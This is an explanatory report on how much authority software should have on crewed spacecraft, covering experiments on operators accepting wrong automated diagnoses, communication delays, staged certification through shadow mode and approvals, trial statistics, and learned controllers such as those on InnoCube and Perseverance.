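The researchers stopped the simulation right after the final decision and asked the students what they had seen. Of the 11 who had accepted the wrong diagnosis, six had not checked all the necessary readings. Four had looked at them all but could not report them correctly, and three of those four remembered a normal nitrogen flow when the display had shown a much lower one. Only one student had understood that the readings contradicted the diagnosis and followed the aid anyway.

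Students did not become more careless after a longer run of correct diagnoses, although the researchers had expected them to. This is mildly reassuring, but 20 diagnoses in two hours cannot show what would happen over a year in which the software is always right. In earlier studies with the same kind of task, the share of people who accepted a wrong diagnosis ranged from 21 to 75 per cent, so none of these figures is a usable estimate of how often astronauts would accept one.

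Spacecraft trainers can easily adopt the method. A simulator can give a wrong diagnosis without warning, and the crew can find out afterwards who noticed. On a long mission, the crew would probably need to repeat the exercise on board.

### Approving quickly or waiting out a veto window

An earlier experiment with a version of the same cabin simulation seemed to favour more automation. In *Automated fault-management in a simulated spaceflight micro-world*, Lorenz and colleagues (2002) compared three levels of help. At the low level, a computerised guide led the operator through the search for a fault. At the medium level, the software diagnosed the fault and recommended a recovery. At the high level, it also carried out the recovery if the operator agreed. The help failed completely in a tenth of the trials.

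Automation made diagnoses faster and more accurate, and reduced workload. Surprisingly, when it failed, operators who had been using the medium level slowed down more than those who had been using the high level. Records of what operators looked at suggest that those who did not have to carry out the recovery themselves had used the spare time to study the fault, and so understood the system better when they had to take over.

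The most automated aid encouraged checking in the 2002 experiment but discouraged it in Berlin, most likely because operators could veto its action in the first case and had to approve it in the second. According to Manzey and colleagues, the high-level aid in the 2002 experiment acted after a fixed interval unless the operator vetoed it. Operators could not speed up the repair by agreeing early, so using the interval to check did not delay it. In Berlin the software started as soon as the student approved, so every second of checking delayed the repair.

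The groups in 2002 worked under different time pressure and improved a great deal with practice, which weakens the comparison. If the explanation is right, though, an approval prompt gives the crew a reason to hurry that a veto window does not. A designer could get some of the same benefit by delaying when the crew can approve. If a fault leaves 40 seconds for the decision, the software could refuse approval for the first 15. The crew might use that time to read the evidence and would still have 25 seconds to approve.

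### Tired operators

Astronauts may have to supervise software after a bad night or a very long day. Another experiment with the Berlin simulation tested 32 engineering students twice, once by day and once between 4 and 8 in the morning, when they had been awake for more than 20 hours. Half had an aid that only named the fault, and the other half had one that also acted after approval. The aid gave each student one wrong diagnosis, in the second session, which was the night session for half of them.

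Seven of the 16 students who received it by day accepted it, compared with only one of 16 at night. The tired students took longer over each diagnosis and checked more of the evidence, apparently because they knew they were tired and tried to compensate. This took more effort and slowed their reactions on a secondary task.

However, when students who had relied on the aid that carried out repairs lost it and had to take over by hand, they did clearly worse at night than by day. A tired crew may therefore be better at checking software than at doing its work.

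The result is compatible with the aviation evidence on sleep inertia, which concerns a different kind of sleepiness. These students had been awake for many hours and had time to adjust, which an astronaut just woken by an alarm does not have.

### The lumberjack effect

Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues (2020), in *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*, defend a general rule behind such results. More automation improves performance while the automation works and worsens performance when it fails. They call this the lumberjack effect, after the saying that taller trees fall harder. The rule rests largely on a 2014 meta-analysis by three of them and another colleague, which combined the results of 18 experiments, including the Berlin ones.

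Each experiment compared at least two amounts of automation. The researchers ranked these from least to most, ranked the results from worst to best, and calculated how closely the two rankings matched. A score of 1 means the rankings were the same, −1 that they were opposite, and 0 that they were unrelated.

| Result | Experiments | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Performance while the automation works | 16 | +0.51 |
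| Performance when people have to take over | 9 | −0.34 |
| Awareness of what the system is doing | 11 | −0.29 |
| Workload, as people rate it themselves | 12 | −0.24 |

The gain in routine performance is the best-supported of these findings. The loss in performance when people have to take over is smaller and is based on half as many experiments. Some experiments found no loss, and workload rose in some and fell in others.

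The meta-analysis also found what looked like a critical boundary between software that analyses a situation and software that chooses or carries out an action. In the six experiments that compared designs on either side of it, the score for taking over was −0.90, which is close to a perfect reversal. That figure calls for caution because only two of the six measured what happened when people took over, and both came from one research group using the same task, the Berlin cabin simulation. The boundary is still plausible, because people who choose actions themselves keep thinking about how the system works.

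Even if the rule holds, choosing the best level of automation also requires knowing how often the software fails and how bad a failure would be, because each step up brings some gain in routine work and some loss when the software fails.

### Nuclear crews and a disputed test

Greg Jamieson and Gyrd Skraaning, who had already questioned whether levels of automation could guide design, tested the rule on professionals instead of students. In their 2020 paper, *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*, licensed nuclear operating crews carried out realistic procedures in a full power plant simulator.

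The crews used software that ran procedures with four different degrees of automation. In each scenario they tested the plant's pressure relief valves, and one valve stuck open. The software could not go on to its next step, and the crew had to recognise the problem and close another valve to stop the loss of coolant. Later disturbances made the same stuck valve a problem again while the crew dealt with other faults.

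Crews with more automation had better situation awareness, as the researchers measured it. The amount of automation had no detectable effect on workload or on how well crews dealt with the failure. These results don't fit the lumberjack effect, under which crews with more automation should have understood the situation less well and handled the failure worse.

Wickens and colleagues made five objections:

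- The valve failed, but the software that supported the crew did not. Software that works correctly would be expected to help with a broken valve.
- The measure of awareness asked operators which readings had been important. An operator can know that a valve's position matters without knowing whether the valve is open.
- The operators themselves reported more trouble staying involved as automation increased, and the researchers gave this little weight.
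- Eight crews may have been too few to reveal a real difference.
- The experiment did not measure routine performance, so it could not show a trade-off between routine work and failures.

In *The Harder They Fall* (2020), the two critics replied and kept their sceptical conclusion. To answer the objection about numbers, they added data from two more scenarios and again found no effect on response time or performance. They also pointed out that the 2014 meta-analysis had accepted indirect measures of awareness, such as people's mistakes, so its supporters were holding the nuclear experiment to a stricter standard than their own evidence.

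The first objection is the most serious, but it is less decisive than it looks. To the crew, software that stops halfway through a procedure has failed, whatever the cause. On spacecraft too, a fault elsewhere can halt working software or give it wrong data, as when Starliner's software relied on a wrong clock in 2019. The two critics later argued that experiments should include many more failures of this kind. They have a point, since a review of experiments on automated driving found only two that had simulated such a failure.

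The nuclear result is therefore good evidence that trained crews can cope when automation stops and they can see that it has stopped. It is much weaker evidence of how they cope when software continues with a wrong diagnosis and gives no sign of uncertainty, which is what misled the students in Berlin. Spacecraft software that cannot establish what is wrong should stop and make that obvious, because crews seem to handle a visible stop better than a plausible mistake.

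### Crews who have to wait for an answer

On the space station, an astronaut who doubts the software can ask controllers in Houston, who have their own displays and can often spot a wrong diagnosis that the crew has accepted. *Risk of Inadequate Human-System Integration Architecture* (Gore, Vera and colleagues, 2021) describes NASA's concern that, as this help becomes slower, a crew may be unable to respond adequately to an unexpected critical malfunction or may fail to notice a dangerous mistake in a procedure.

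Early trials of communication delay placed crews at an undersea base, in desert vehicles and habitats, at an Arctic research station and in a 105-day isolation study in Moscow. The crews practised spacewalks, collected samples and drove robots, but none of the trials simulated the failure of a vital system.

In 2012, NASA's Autonomous Mission Operations project put crews in a mock deep-space habitat in Houston, where they handled routine work, equipment failures and a medical emergency while flight controllers supported them over a delayed link. The one-way delays ranged from a few seconds, as on a mission to the Moon, to five minutes, and included a 50-second delay.

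The crews and controllers first worked much as they would with the space station today. They then repeated the work with tools meant for long delays, including text messages, electronic procedures that both sides could follow and better displays of faults. With the station methods, workload generally rose with the delay for both groups. The new tools reduced workload, and the crew's workload no longer rose when the delay grew from 50 seconds to five minutes.

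This result may mean that a delay is hardest to manage when it is long enough to break up a conversation but short enough that people still try to hold one. With a five-minute delay, the crew send a complete message and do something else until the answer comes. However, NASA introduced the tools together, so the trial cannot show which ones helped. It also relied heavily on people's ratings of their own workload, and a crew that feels comfortable may still be making mistakes.

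### Fifty seconds on the space station

NASA has also delayed communication with astronauts in orbit. During a 166-day mission, three astronauts on the space station and 18 ground support staff carried out some tasks with normal communication and others with a one-way delay of 50 seconds, which added at least 100 seconds to every exchange.

When participants rated their tasks afterwards, they reported poorer communication, lower well-being and more stress and frustration with the delay. In interviews, the astronauts said that the delay mattered most for tasks that required a lot of talking or gave them little freedom to proceed on their own. Those comments may be the most useful part of the study for designers. A 50-second delay each way adds nearly 17 minutes to a procedure if the crew must wait for confirmation after each of ten steps, but less than two minutes if they confirm only once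 at the end.

The study's advantage over the others is that its participants were astronauts living in space. But there were only three, they rated their own performance, and they were not dealing with an emergency that threatened the vehicle. The result shows that delay makes ordinary work more frustrating, but not how much longer a crew would take to find a leak.

### Planning their own day

Controllers can also give a crew more freedom before any communication delay arises. Station astronauts normally follow a detailed timetable from planners on the ground. In one trial, NASA let crew on the station schedule some of their own work with Playbook, a planning program from its Ames Research Center. The program marks activities that break a rule, such as two experiments that need the same equipment at once, and the crew decides how to fix the conflict.

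Self-scheduling suits missions with long communication delays, because a crew whose morning repair overruns can move the afternoon's work without waiting for a new timetable from the ground. A poor schedule also usually wastes time rather than endangering lives, so self-scheduling is a sensible first step towards more independence. However, success at it is weak evidence of how the same crew would handle an emergency.

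### An assistant in place of mission control

NASA hopes that diagnostic software can replace some of the ground's advice about faults when that advice would arrive too late. *Operator Performance Evaluation of Fault Management Interfaces for Next-Generation Spacecraft* tested two designs for a cockpit in which electronic displays and checklists replace switches and paper. The designs offered two levels of automation, and the researchers measured how much the automation helped users. The Advanced Caution and Warning System belongs to the same line of work.

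The Berlin results are directly relevant to such assistants. Near Earth, both the crew and a room full of specialists can catch a wrong diagnosis. At Mars, if the fault is urgent, only the crew can catch it, and they may have less reason to doubt the software because they have no other source of expertise. A second astronaut who checks the evidence separately could replace some of the lost protection. If two people judged independently and each accepted a wrong diagnosis 40 per cent of the time, both would accept it only 16 per cent of the time. Two people at the same screen do not judge independently, so the second should ideally see the readings before the diagnosis.

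The value of an assistant also depends on how often a crew will need one. If a spacecraft had one urgent and unfamiliar failure a year on average, a crew on a three-year mission would face at least one with a probability of

$$1 - e^{-3} \approx 95\%$$

Such a crew would almost certainly have to diagnose a serious problem without timely help. But these problems would be too rare for the crew to learn from experience when the assistant makes mistakes, so they will have to learn this in training.

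### From engineering students to astronauts

Astronauts know their vehicle far better than a student can know a simulation after two days, and they have more reason to take a warning seriously, so they might catch many of the errors that the students missed. But the students expected trouble because a fault occurred every few minutes, while an astronaut may go months without one. The Berlin researchers suspected that laboratory experiments lasting a few hours understate how far skills decline in real work.

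The differences between conditions are therefore safer to apply to astronauts than the percentages. It is reasonable to expect astronauts, too, to check software more carefully after seeing it fail, and to lose skill at tasks it does for them. Using the 43 or 20 per cent figure in a risk calculation for a lunar lander would be a mistake.

The lack of real danger is harder to correct for. Everyone in these experiments knew their lives were not at risk, even the nuclear operators, who had the most realistic simulator. Fear might make a crew more careful, or it might narrow their attention to one display.

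Sauer, Hockey and Wastell (2000) studied how well skills last by training 25 people to run a simulated spacecraft life-support system. They retested 17 of them after eight months without practice, about as long as a journey to Mars. The expected general decline in performance did not occur. With complex faults, however, people concentrated more on the main control task and gave less attention to everything else. A crew doing the same might stabilise the cabin air correctly but miss an alarm from another system, so refresher training should include overlapping faults.

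## Testing software before it is given more authority

Experiments on crews can measure how well people catch software's mistakes. Before engineers let a function act without crew confirmation, they need to test the software itself to find out how often it makes mistakes. They can raise the level of autonomy one step at a time and ask for new evidence at each.

### From analysis to acting alone

The table applies such a sequence to the function that closes the hatch of a leaking module. NASA's human-rating rules do not prescribe these steps, but most have precedents in earlier programmes.

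| Step | Evidence it adds | What would send the function back |
|---|---|---|
| Analysis | The ways in which closing the hatch, or failing to, could hurt someone | A hazard that the design does not address |
| Simulation with injected faults | Responses to leaks and sensor failures too dangerous to create for real | A wrong response, or a fault that the simulator cannot reproduce |
| Ground tests | The behaviour of real sensors, motors and seals | Hardware that behaves differently from the simulation |
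| Uncrewed flight | The whole vehicle working together in space | A result that engineers cannot explain |
| Shadow mode with a crew aboard | How often the software would act wrongly in daily life | Repeated false alarms, or a missed leak |
| Action with approval | The effects of real closures, and whether the crew understand the proposals | A wrong proposal, especially one that the crew approved |
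| Action unless vetoed | Whether the crew can catch an error in time | A justified veto, or a window too short for anyone to check |
| Action alone | Performance when nobody checks first | A wrong closure, or a change to the vehicle that the tests did not cover |

Approval corresponds to level 3 in NASA's "act" column, veto to levels 4 and 5, and acting alone to level 6.

Uncrewed flight comes before shadow mode because it puts nobody at risk. But people breathe out moisture, open hatches and block air vents, so software that was reliable in an empty cabin may raise false alarms in an occupied one.

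How far back in testing a function goes depends on what caused the error. If the hatch closed late because its motor was slower than expected, engineers can correct the expected speed and repeat the ground tests. If the software encountered a kind of leak nobody had considered, they have to return to the analysis and repeat every later step that relied on it.

Fault-injection tests should reproduce the cause of a problem as well as its result. Boeing's simulator tests for MCAS reproduced only the result. Engineers testing the hatch software should give it a drifting pressure reading and have it determine whether there is a leak.

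Controllers gradually gave more authority to Orbital Express, a pair of uncrewed US satellites that practised docking and repairs in 2007. *A Method for Lunar Surface Autonomy Certification* describes how the satellites at first stopped after every scripted command and waited for permission from the ground. Controllers removed more of these stops as the mission went on. In the last scenario, one satellite undocked, flew around the other, captured it and transferred propellant and a battery without waiting for permission. Before the first capture, controllers had the robotic arm approach its target without grasping it and compared the motion with their simulations.

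Not every function needs to reach the last step. A vent that can wait for hours may stay at the approval step permanently. A launch abort leaves no time for approval or veto, so the software must go straight from shadow mode to acting alone. The evidence for letting it act alone has to come from tests in which engineers create the emergency. In January 2020, for example, SpaceX deliberately triggered an abort during the ascent of an empty Crew Dragon.

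### Shadow mode

In shadow mode, software runs on live data while engineers record its decisions without carrying them out. They later compare those decisions with what the crew did and with what was wrong. When the software and the crew disagree, someone has to work out which was right, because the crew may have made the mistake. The crew should not see the software's decisions during the trial, because they might follow them, and agreement would then not be good evidence that the software was right.

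Shadow mode is much better at measuring false alarms than missed emergencies. Suppose the hatch software runs for 180 days on an occupied station and never wrongly orders a closure. This is useful evidence about false alarms, but if no module leaks in that time, the trial can't show whether the software would miss a leak. Engineers can partly make up for this by adding simulated leaks to the live data, as NASA did with simulated faults when it tested its diagnostic software on data from Orion.

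Shadow mode also cannot test the effects of the software's own actions. If the software would have closed the hatch two minutes into a leak but the crew closed it after six, the data from the four minutes in between show what happened with the hatch open. With it shut, the software's next decisions might have been quite different. Only the later steps, in which the software acts, can test these effects.

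### The limits of counting successes

A long run of successes is reassuring, but it rules out less than people tend to assume. If a function fails with probability $p$ on each trial, and the trials are independent, the chance of $n$ successes in a row is $(1-p)^n$. The 95 per cent upper bound on the failure rate is the value of $p$ that makes this chance 5 per cent:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p = 1-0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

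The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. The approximation is good for more than about 30 trials.

| Successes in a row, with no failures | 95 per cent upper bound on the failure rate |
|---|---|
| 1 | 95% |
| 2 | 78% |
| 7 | 35% |
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 120 | 2.5% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

The 95 per cent figure is an upper bound on the failure rate of a lander that has landed once, not an estimate of how likely it is to crash next time. One success is weak evidence against even a very high failure rate, so confidence in the lander has to come from other evidence.

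As Orbital Express moved from the lowest level of autonomy to the highest, it carried out seven operations in which cameras guided the arm. Even if all seven went perfectly, that count alone would be compatible with a failure rate of about one in three. The controllers had better grounds for removing approvals, because they had compared each operation in detail with a simulation.

If landing results were the only evidence, it would take about 120 successful landings in a row to show that a lander meets NASA's limit of a 1-in-40 chance of losing the crew, or 60 years at two landings a year. Showing a failure rate below one in 1,000 would take about 3,000 successes in a row, and a single failure would raise the requirement to about 4,700 trials.

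After a failure, engineers usually change the software. They cannot simply add the new version's successes to the old version's total, because the change may have introduced another error. But they do not always have to start from zero. For example, if they can show that correcting the hatch software's alarm messages cannot affect how it locates a leak, the earlier trials of leak location still count.

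### Unrepresentative trials

The calculation assumes that the trials resemble the situations the software will meet in use. Simulations can easily supply 3,000 trials, but they may omit some features of those situations. *A Method for Lunar Surface Autonomy Certification* calls the difference between simulation and reality the "reality gap" and divides it into two types. Observational gaps arise when simulated sensor data are too clean or too coarse. Action gaps arise when the simulation simplifies what happens after a command, for example by ignoring the delay before a motor responds.

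More simulated trials cannot show how the software behaves in situations the simulator cannot produce. Suppose these make up 1 per cent of real situations, and the software fails in half of them. Its real failure rate is then at least 0.5 per cent. A million simulated trials without a failure would give an upper bound of 0.0003 per cent, which is correct for the simulator but more than 1,000 times too low for the spacecraft.

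Before Starliner's first flight, Boeing tested the mission in separate segments, and its joint test with the rocket's software ended when the capsule separated. In flight, an incorrectly set clock disrupted the mission just after separation. Repeating that joint test 3,000 times would have produced 3,000 successes, because every run would have stopped before the failure. A single test that continued to the engine burn would probably have exposed the error.

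Engineers can correct a simulator with measurements from real equipment, as the lunar paper recommends. For instance, they might measure the resistance an arm meets when digging in artificial Moon dust, then adjust the simulated dust to match. This improves the simulator for the conditions they measured, but the correction is less reliable in lunar gravity, which a test bed on Earth cannot fully reproduce.

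Testing a task in parts creates a related problem. The lunar paper splits the job of moving a load with a robotic arm into five "atomic" tasks: finding the handle, moving to it, gripping it, moving the load and letting go. If each works 99.7 per cent of the time and failures are independent, the whole sequence works only

$$0.997^5 \approx 98.5\%$$

of the time. The failure rate for the job is about five times the rate for each part, before counting any failures that appear only when the parts work together. The paper therefore requires trials of the combined tasks and of the complete system as well.

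### Flight tests for human rating

Under NASA's human-rating rules, flight tests check that the hardware and software work together in the real environment. They also check the analytical models that engineers use for conditions too dangerous or too rare to fly through on purpose. Each programme chooses the number and type of its test flights and has to justify its choice to NASA.

The number of test flights is always small. Crew Dragon made one uncrewed trip to the space station before it carried astronauts there. By the 3/n rule, one successful flight provides almost no evidence about the failure rate, so its value lies mainly in checking the models' predictions. If thousands of measurements from the flight match those predictions, engineers have reason to trust the same models about a failure that has never occurred in flight. If the measurements don't match, engineers have less reason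 to trust the models than before, even if the flight succeeded.

A test flight cannot validate equipment that is not on board, and NASA's inspector general found in March 2026 that the uncrewed demonstrations of the Artemis lunar landers would omit some crew systems. NASA OIG's *Artemis Lander Program Faces Schedule Delays and Unmitigated Crew Safety Risks* describes gaps in testing and in the analysis of how crews would survive an emergency, although it credits NASA with working to reduce hazards. NASA would have no way to rescue astronauts stranded in space or on the Moon.

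If a demonstration lander flies without a complete life-support system, the software that manages life support will run in flight for the first time with people depending on it. A successful landing would then be good evidence that the guidance software works, but it would provide no evidence about the software that controls the cabin air.

NASA accepted such a gap with Orion, which flew around the Moon without a complete life-support system on the uncrewed Artemis I mission in 2022. The Artemis II crew were therefore the first to use the full system in space. To limit the danger, they spent about a day testing it in Earth orbit, where they could have returned home quickly, before leaving for the Moon. A lander's crew could run similar checks while docked in lunar orbit, but they could test the cabin under landing conditions only by landing.

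The cabin demonstrations that NASA announced in October 2026 could close part of the gap for the software if they included the flight computers, real sensors and injected faults.

### Learned models

Engineers can test a hand-written rule on each side of every threshold it contains. A learned model, such as a neural network, has no list of thresholds to check. Its response depends on many inputs at once, and two similar situations may produce different actions.

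*LeLaR* (Djebko, Baumann and colleagues, 2025) describes a neural network that turns a 4.2-kilogram satellite called InnoCube by adjusting the speed of its reaction wheels. The team trained it by reinforcement learning, in which software learns by trial and error to increase a numerical reward. Once a second, the network receives 39 numbers, including the pointing error, the wheel speeds and the magnetic field. Even if each number could take only ten values, there would be $10^{39}$ combinations. A 15-minute test covers 900 of them, and most differ only slightly from the one before, so they are far from independent trials.

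The team trained the network entirely in simulation. Because neural networks often fail outside the conditions of their training, they varied the simulated satellite's resistance to turning by up to 15 per cent about each axis. Shortly before launch, they learned that the real wheels were hard to measure and control at low speeds, which the training had not accounted for.

Djebko and colleagues then gave the network authority in stages. In the first tests in orbit, operators commanded it live for at most about 12 minutes while the satellite passed over the ground station. Later it ran unsupervised for up to 15 minutes at a time. A separate "safety cage" compared the satellite's data with fixed limits and could switch the network off, leaving the satellite idle. The network performed reliably in repeated turns. The team also compared it with the satellite's ordinary controller under the same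 conditions.

This is good evidence that a network trained only in simulation can turn a real satellite. It provides little evidence of how the network would perform over months of continuous use or with a broken wheel. Going idle would also not be a safe fallback for a crewed vehicle during an engine burn.

AFRL (2026) reported a similar test in July, in which a neural network controlled where a small uncrewed satellite pointed for a single orbit, without human intervention. The flight also carried a watchdog to detect unfamiliar situations and guardrails, a form of runtime assurance, to prevent unsafe commands. Both ran in shadow mode, so they could not override the neural network. A crewed vehicle would need the reverse arrangement, with active protections and the new controller in shadow mode. Engineers could see when the protections would have stepped in, but the test could not show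 that a switch to the backup would have worked.

Aviation regulators have been more cautious. EASA's 2024 guidance on machine learning keeps learned components out of the most critical functions and does not cover reinforcement learning, the method used to train both satellite controllers.

Runtime assurance can restrain a learned model only where someone can write a limit for the danger involved. For example, a monitor can stop a thruster command that would cause a collision, but writing one that detects a plausible, incorrect diagnosis of a leak is much harder.

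### What existing systems may do

Several spacecraft already carry software that advises people or acts for them. The table separates crewed from uncrewed spacecraft because software's record on an uncrewed vehicle does not transfer directly to a crewed one.

| System | Crew aboard? | Can it act? |
|---|---|---|
| Fault protection on the International Space Station | Yes | Yes. It can close ventilation valves between modules and switch to a backup computer. |
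| The station's robot-arm computer | Yes | Yes, but it often stops for an operator's permission. |
| Astrobee, the station's free-flying robots | Yes | They steer themselves around the cabin and inspect it. |
| CIMON, a talking assistant first tested on the station in 2018 | Yes | It could move itself and display instructions, but not operate the station. |
| Wukong AI, on China's Tiangong station since 2025 | Yes | No. It answers the crew's questions. |
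| Claude as a route planner for the Perseverance rover | No | No. People on Earth check the route and send it. |
| Perseverance's onboard planner | No | Yes. It schedules the rover's activities within limits set by people. |
| The neural networks on InnoCube and AFRL's satellite | No | Yes, during short tests. |
| AstroForge's Solo | No | Not yet. The company plans to give it control in 2027. |

Among the systems in the table that operate near people, the station's fault protection has the most authority, and it follows fixed rules. CIMON and Wukong AI rely on learned models, but they mainly give information, and a person decides what to do with it. Years of good answers from such an assistant would not show that it could safely operate a valve. A wrong answer can still do harm, as the experiments in Berlin demonstrated.

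The robot-arm computer shows a drawback of moving too slowly from one step to the next. *A Method for Lunar Surface Autonomy Certification* reports that the computer's frequent requests for permission unintentionally encouraged complacency among operators. NASA also treats every script the computer produces as flight software, so flight controllers must validate each one on a detailed simulator. This validation reduces the risk but uses up much of the time the automation was supposed to save.

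On 8 and 10 December 2025, Perseverance drove 210 and 246 metres along routes planned by Claude, an AI model made by Anthropic. *NASA's Perseverance Mars rover completes its 1st drive planned by AI* (Kuthunur) explains that Claude used the same images and slope data as human planners to choose the points the rover should pass through. According to *NASA tests AI route planning for Perseverance rover drives on Mars* (Buntz, 2026), engineers then ran the commands through a "digital twin", a detailed simulation of the rover, and checked more than 500,000 variables before sending them. The route needed one minor adjustment, according to *NASA's perseverance rover completed first-ever AI-planned drive on Mars* (Geo News).

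Two successful rover drives provide little evidence of how often Claude would plan a bad route. The engineers did not need that evidence because they checked each plan instead of certifying the planner. Checking every plan works for a rover that can wait for its instructions, but it cannot replace certification for software that must close a hatch within three minutes.

Perseverance's onboard planner had to be shown to be reliable before it was given authority, because it decides when to carry out activities and changes the schedule if one overruns. Its purpose is to waste less of the rover's time and energy, according to Chien, Francis and Gaines in *The AI Upgrade Helping Perseverance Work Smarter on Mars* (2026). Mission planners had used a program with the same scheduling logic on Earth since the rover landed in 2021, so they knew how the planner behaved before it took over on Mars. The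 software reached the rover in late 2023 and has raised its scientific productivity by more than 10 per cent, according to Aerospace America's *First autonomous mission planning system to run on another planet boosted rover's productivity, paper finds* (2026). That figure measures the benefit of delegation, not its safety, although the rover would probably not have become more productive if it had kept having to stop and wait for help.

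### AstroForge's shadow flight

AstroForge, a company that wants to mine asteroids, plans to use shadow mode as a step towards giving software full control of a spacecraft. Wall (2026), in *Asteroid-mining company AstroForge to launch world's 1st autonomous space mission in 2027*, reports that its Solo model will first run in shadow mode on DeepSpace-2, a probe bound for a near-Earth asteroid. Solo will then control a second spacecraft, Autonomy-1, in early 2027. The company intends to send Autonomy-1 no commands after it separates from its rocket. Neither spacecraft will carry people.

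Delays to DeepSpace-2 may now reverse the order. If Autonomy-1 keeps its date, Solo could take control on that mission before its shadow flight on DeepSpace-2 has begun. DeepSpace-2 was due to share a rocket with the lunar lander IM-3, whose builder expects to launch in March or April 2027, according to Jspace News' *Intuitive Machines revenue rises to $269 million in Q3* (2026). AstroForge's website also lists DeepSpace-2 for 2027.

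The company could wait, or it could replace the shadow flight with recorded data and simulation. Replacing the flight might be reasonable for a spacecraft that risks only the company's money, but it would be a poor precedent for a crewed vehicle, where the shadow flight is the last chance to find a mistake before it can hurt someone. Even in the planned order, DeepSpace-2 would test Solo on only one mission, and good decisions there might not carry over to a spacecraft with different equipment.

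### A 2025 method for certifying lunar robots

*A Method for Lunar Surface Autonomy Certification* sets out four phases for gradually giving a robot's software more authority. Phase 0 consists of design, ground tests and simulation. In Phase I, people on Earth operate the robot while its software watches for problems, suggests plans and learns from the data. In Phase II, the software takes control, but people approve its plans and can stop it. In Phase III, the software works alone, with occasional checks.

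Two of the method's rules would also be useful on crewed vehicles. The first is that the robot repeats the same tasks at the same site in Phases I and II, so engineers can compare the software's results directly with those of human operators. The second is that any change in the surroundings requires a new review. Adding a second rover, a habitat or an astronaut might invalidate the approval for driving but not the approval for using the arm, and earlier trials may count towards the new certificate.

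The method is less convincing on how many trials are enough. It suggests a target success rate, such as 99.7 per cent, and calculates the number of trials with a formula for sampling from a small population of known size. For a robot with 200 planned tasks, the formula can never require more than 200 trials. The 3/n rule requires about 1,000 trials without a failure to show a 99.7 per cent success rate in continued use. The smaller number is valid only if the trials are a random sample from a fixed list of tasks, and a robot that will work for years has no such list.

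A success rate of 99.7 per cent may also be too low for a robot working near people, because at ten such tasks a day it would fail about once a month. According to the paper, the threshold should depend on whether a failure could injure someone. A programme could therefore set a stricter threshold, but it would need more trials.

A planned test of the method will use a robotic arm attached to a stationary lunar lander. The arm will finish its main job under human control before the software operates it, and no astronauts will be nearby. This is a sensible place to begin because little can go wrong. For the same reason, success there would not by itself justify letting the software work beside a crew.

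### What astronauts say they would accept

Crews will have to live with whatever authority engineers grant the software. For the doctoral dissertation *Integrating Artificial Intelligence in Human-Rated Spacecraft Systems for Long Duration Spaceflight Missions*, Anderson (2026) surveyed people likely to use such systems. Of the 123 people, 25 replied, and most of them had been astronauts or had taken part in simulated missions on Earth.

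None of the 25 favoured fully autonomous decisions by AI. They preferred an assistant under human supervision, considered it essential that an override always be available, and wanted reliability to be closer to perfect as the stakes rose. They would accept more risk in scientific experiments than in life support or navigation. All of them wanted to help develop and train the systems they would use.

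The sample is small, and people with strong views may have been more likely to reply. Even a random sample of 25 could include nobody who favoured full autonomy when about one in ten of the whole group did. The survey is also evidence only of what crews want, not of what would keep them safe. Astronauts already fly on rockets whose abort systems can act without their approval.

Anderson concludes that AI needs graded assurance, meaning more demanding tests for more critical systems. The lunar paper reaches a similar conclusion from an engineering perspective. Neither proposal binds NASA. Grading by criticality alone would also leave out time to effect. Life support is critical whether a leak becomes dangerous in five hours or three minutes, but an astronaut can supervise the software the way the respondents wanted only in the slower case.
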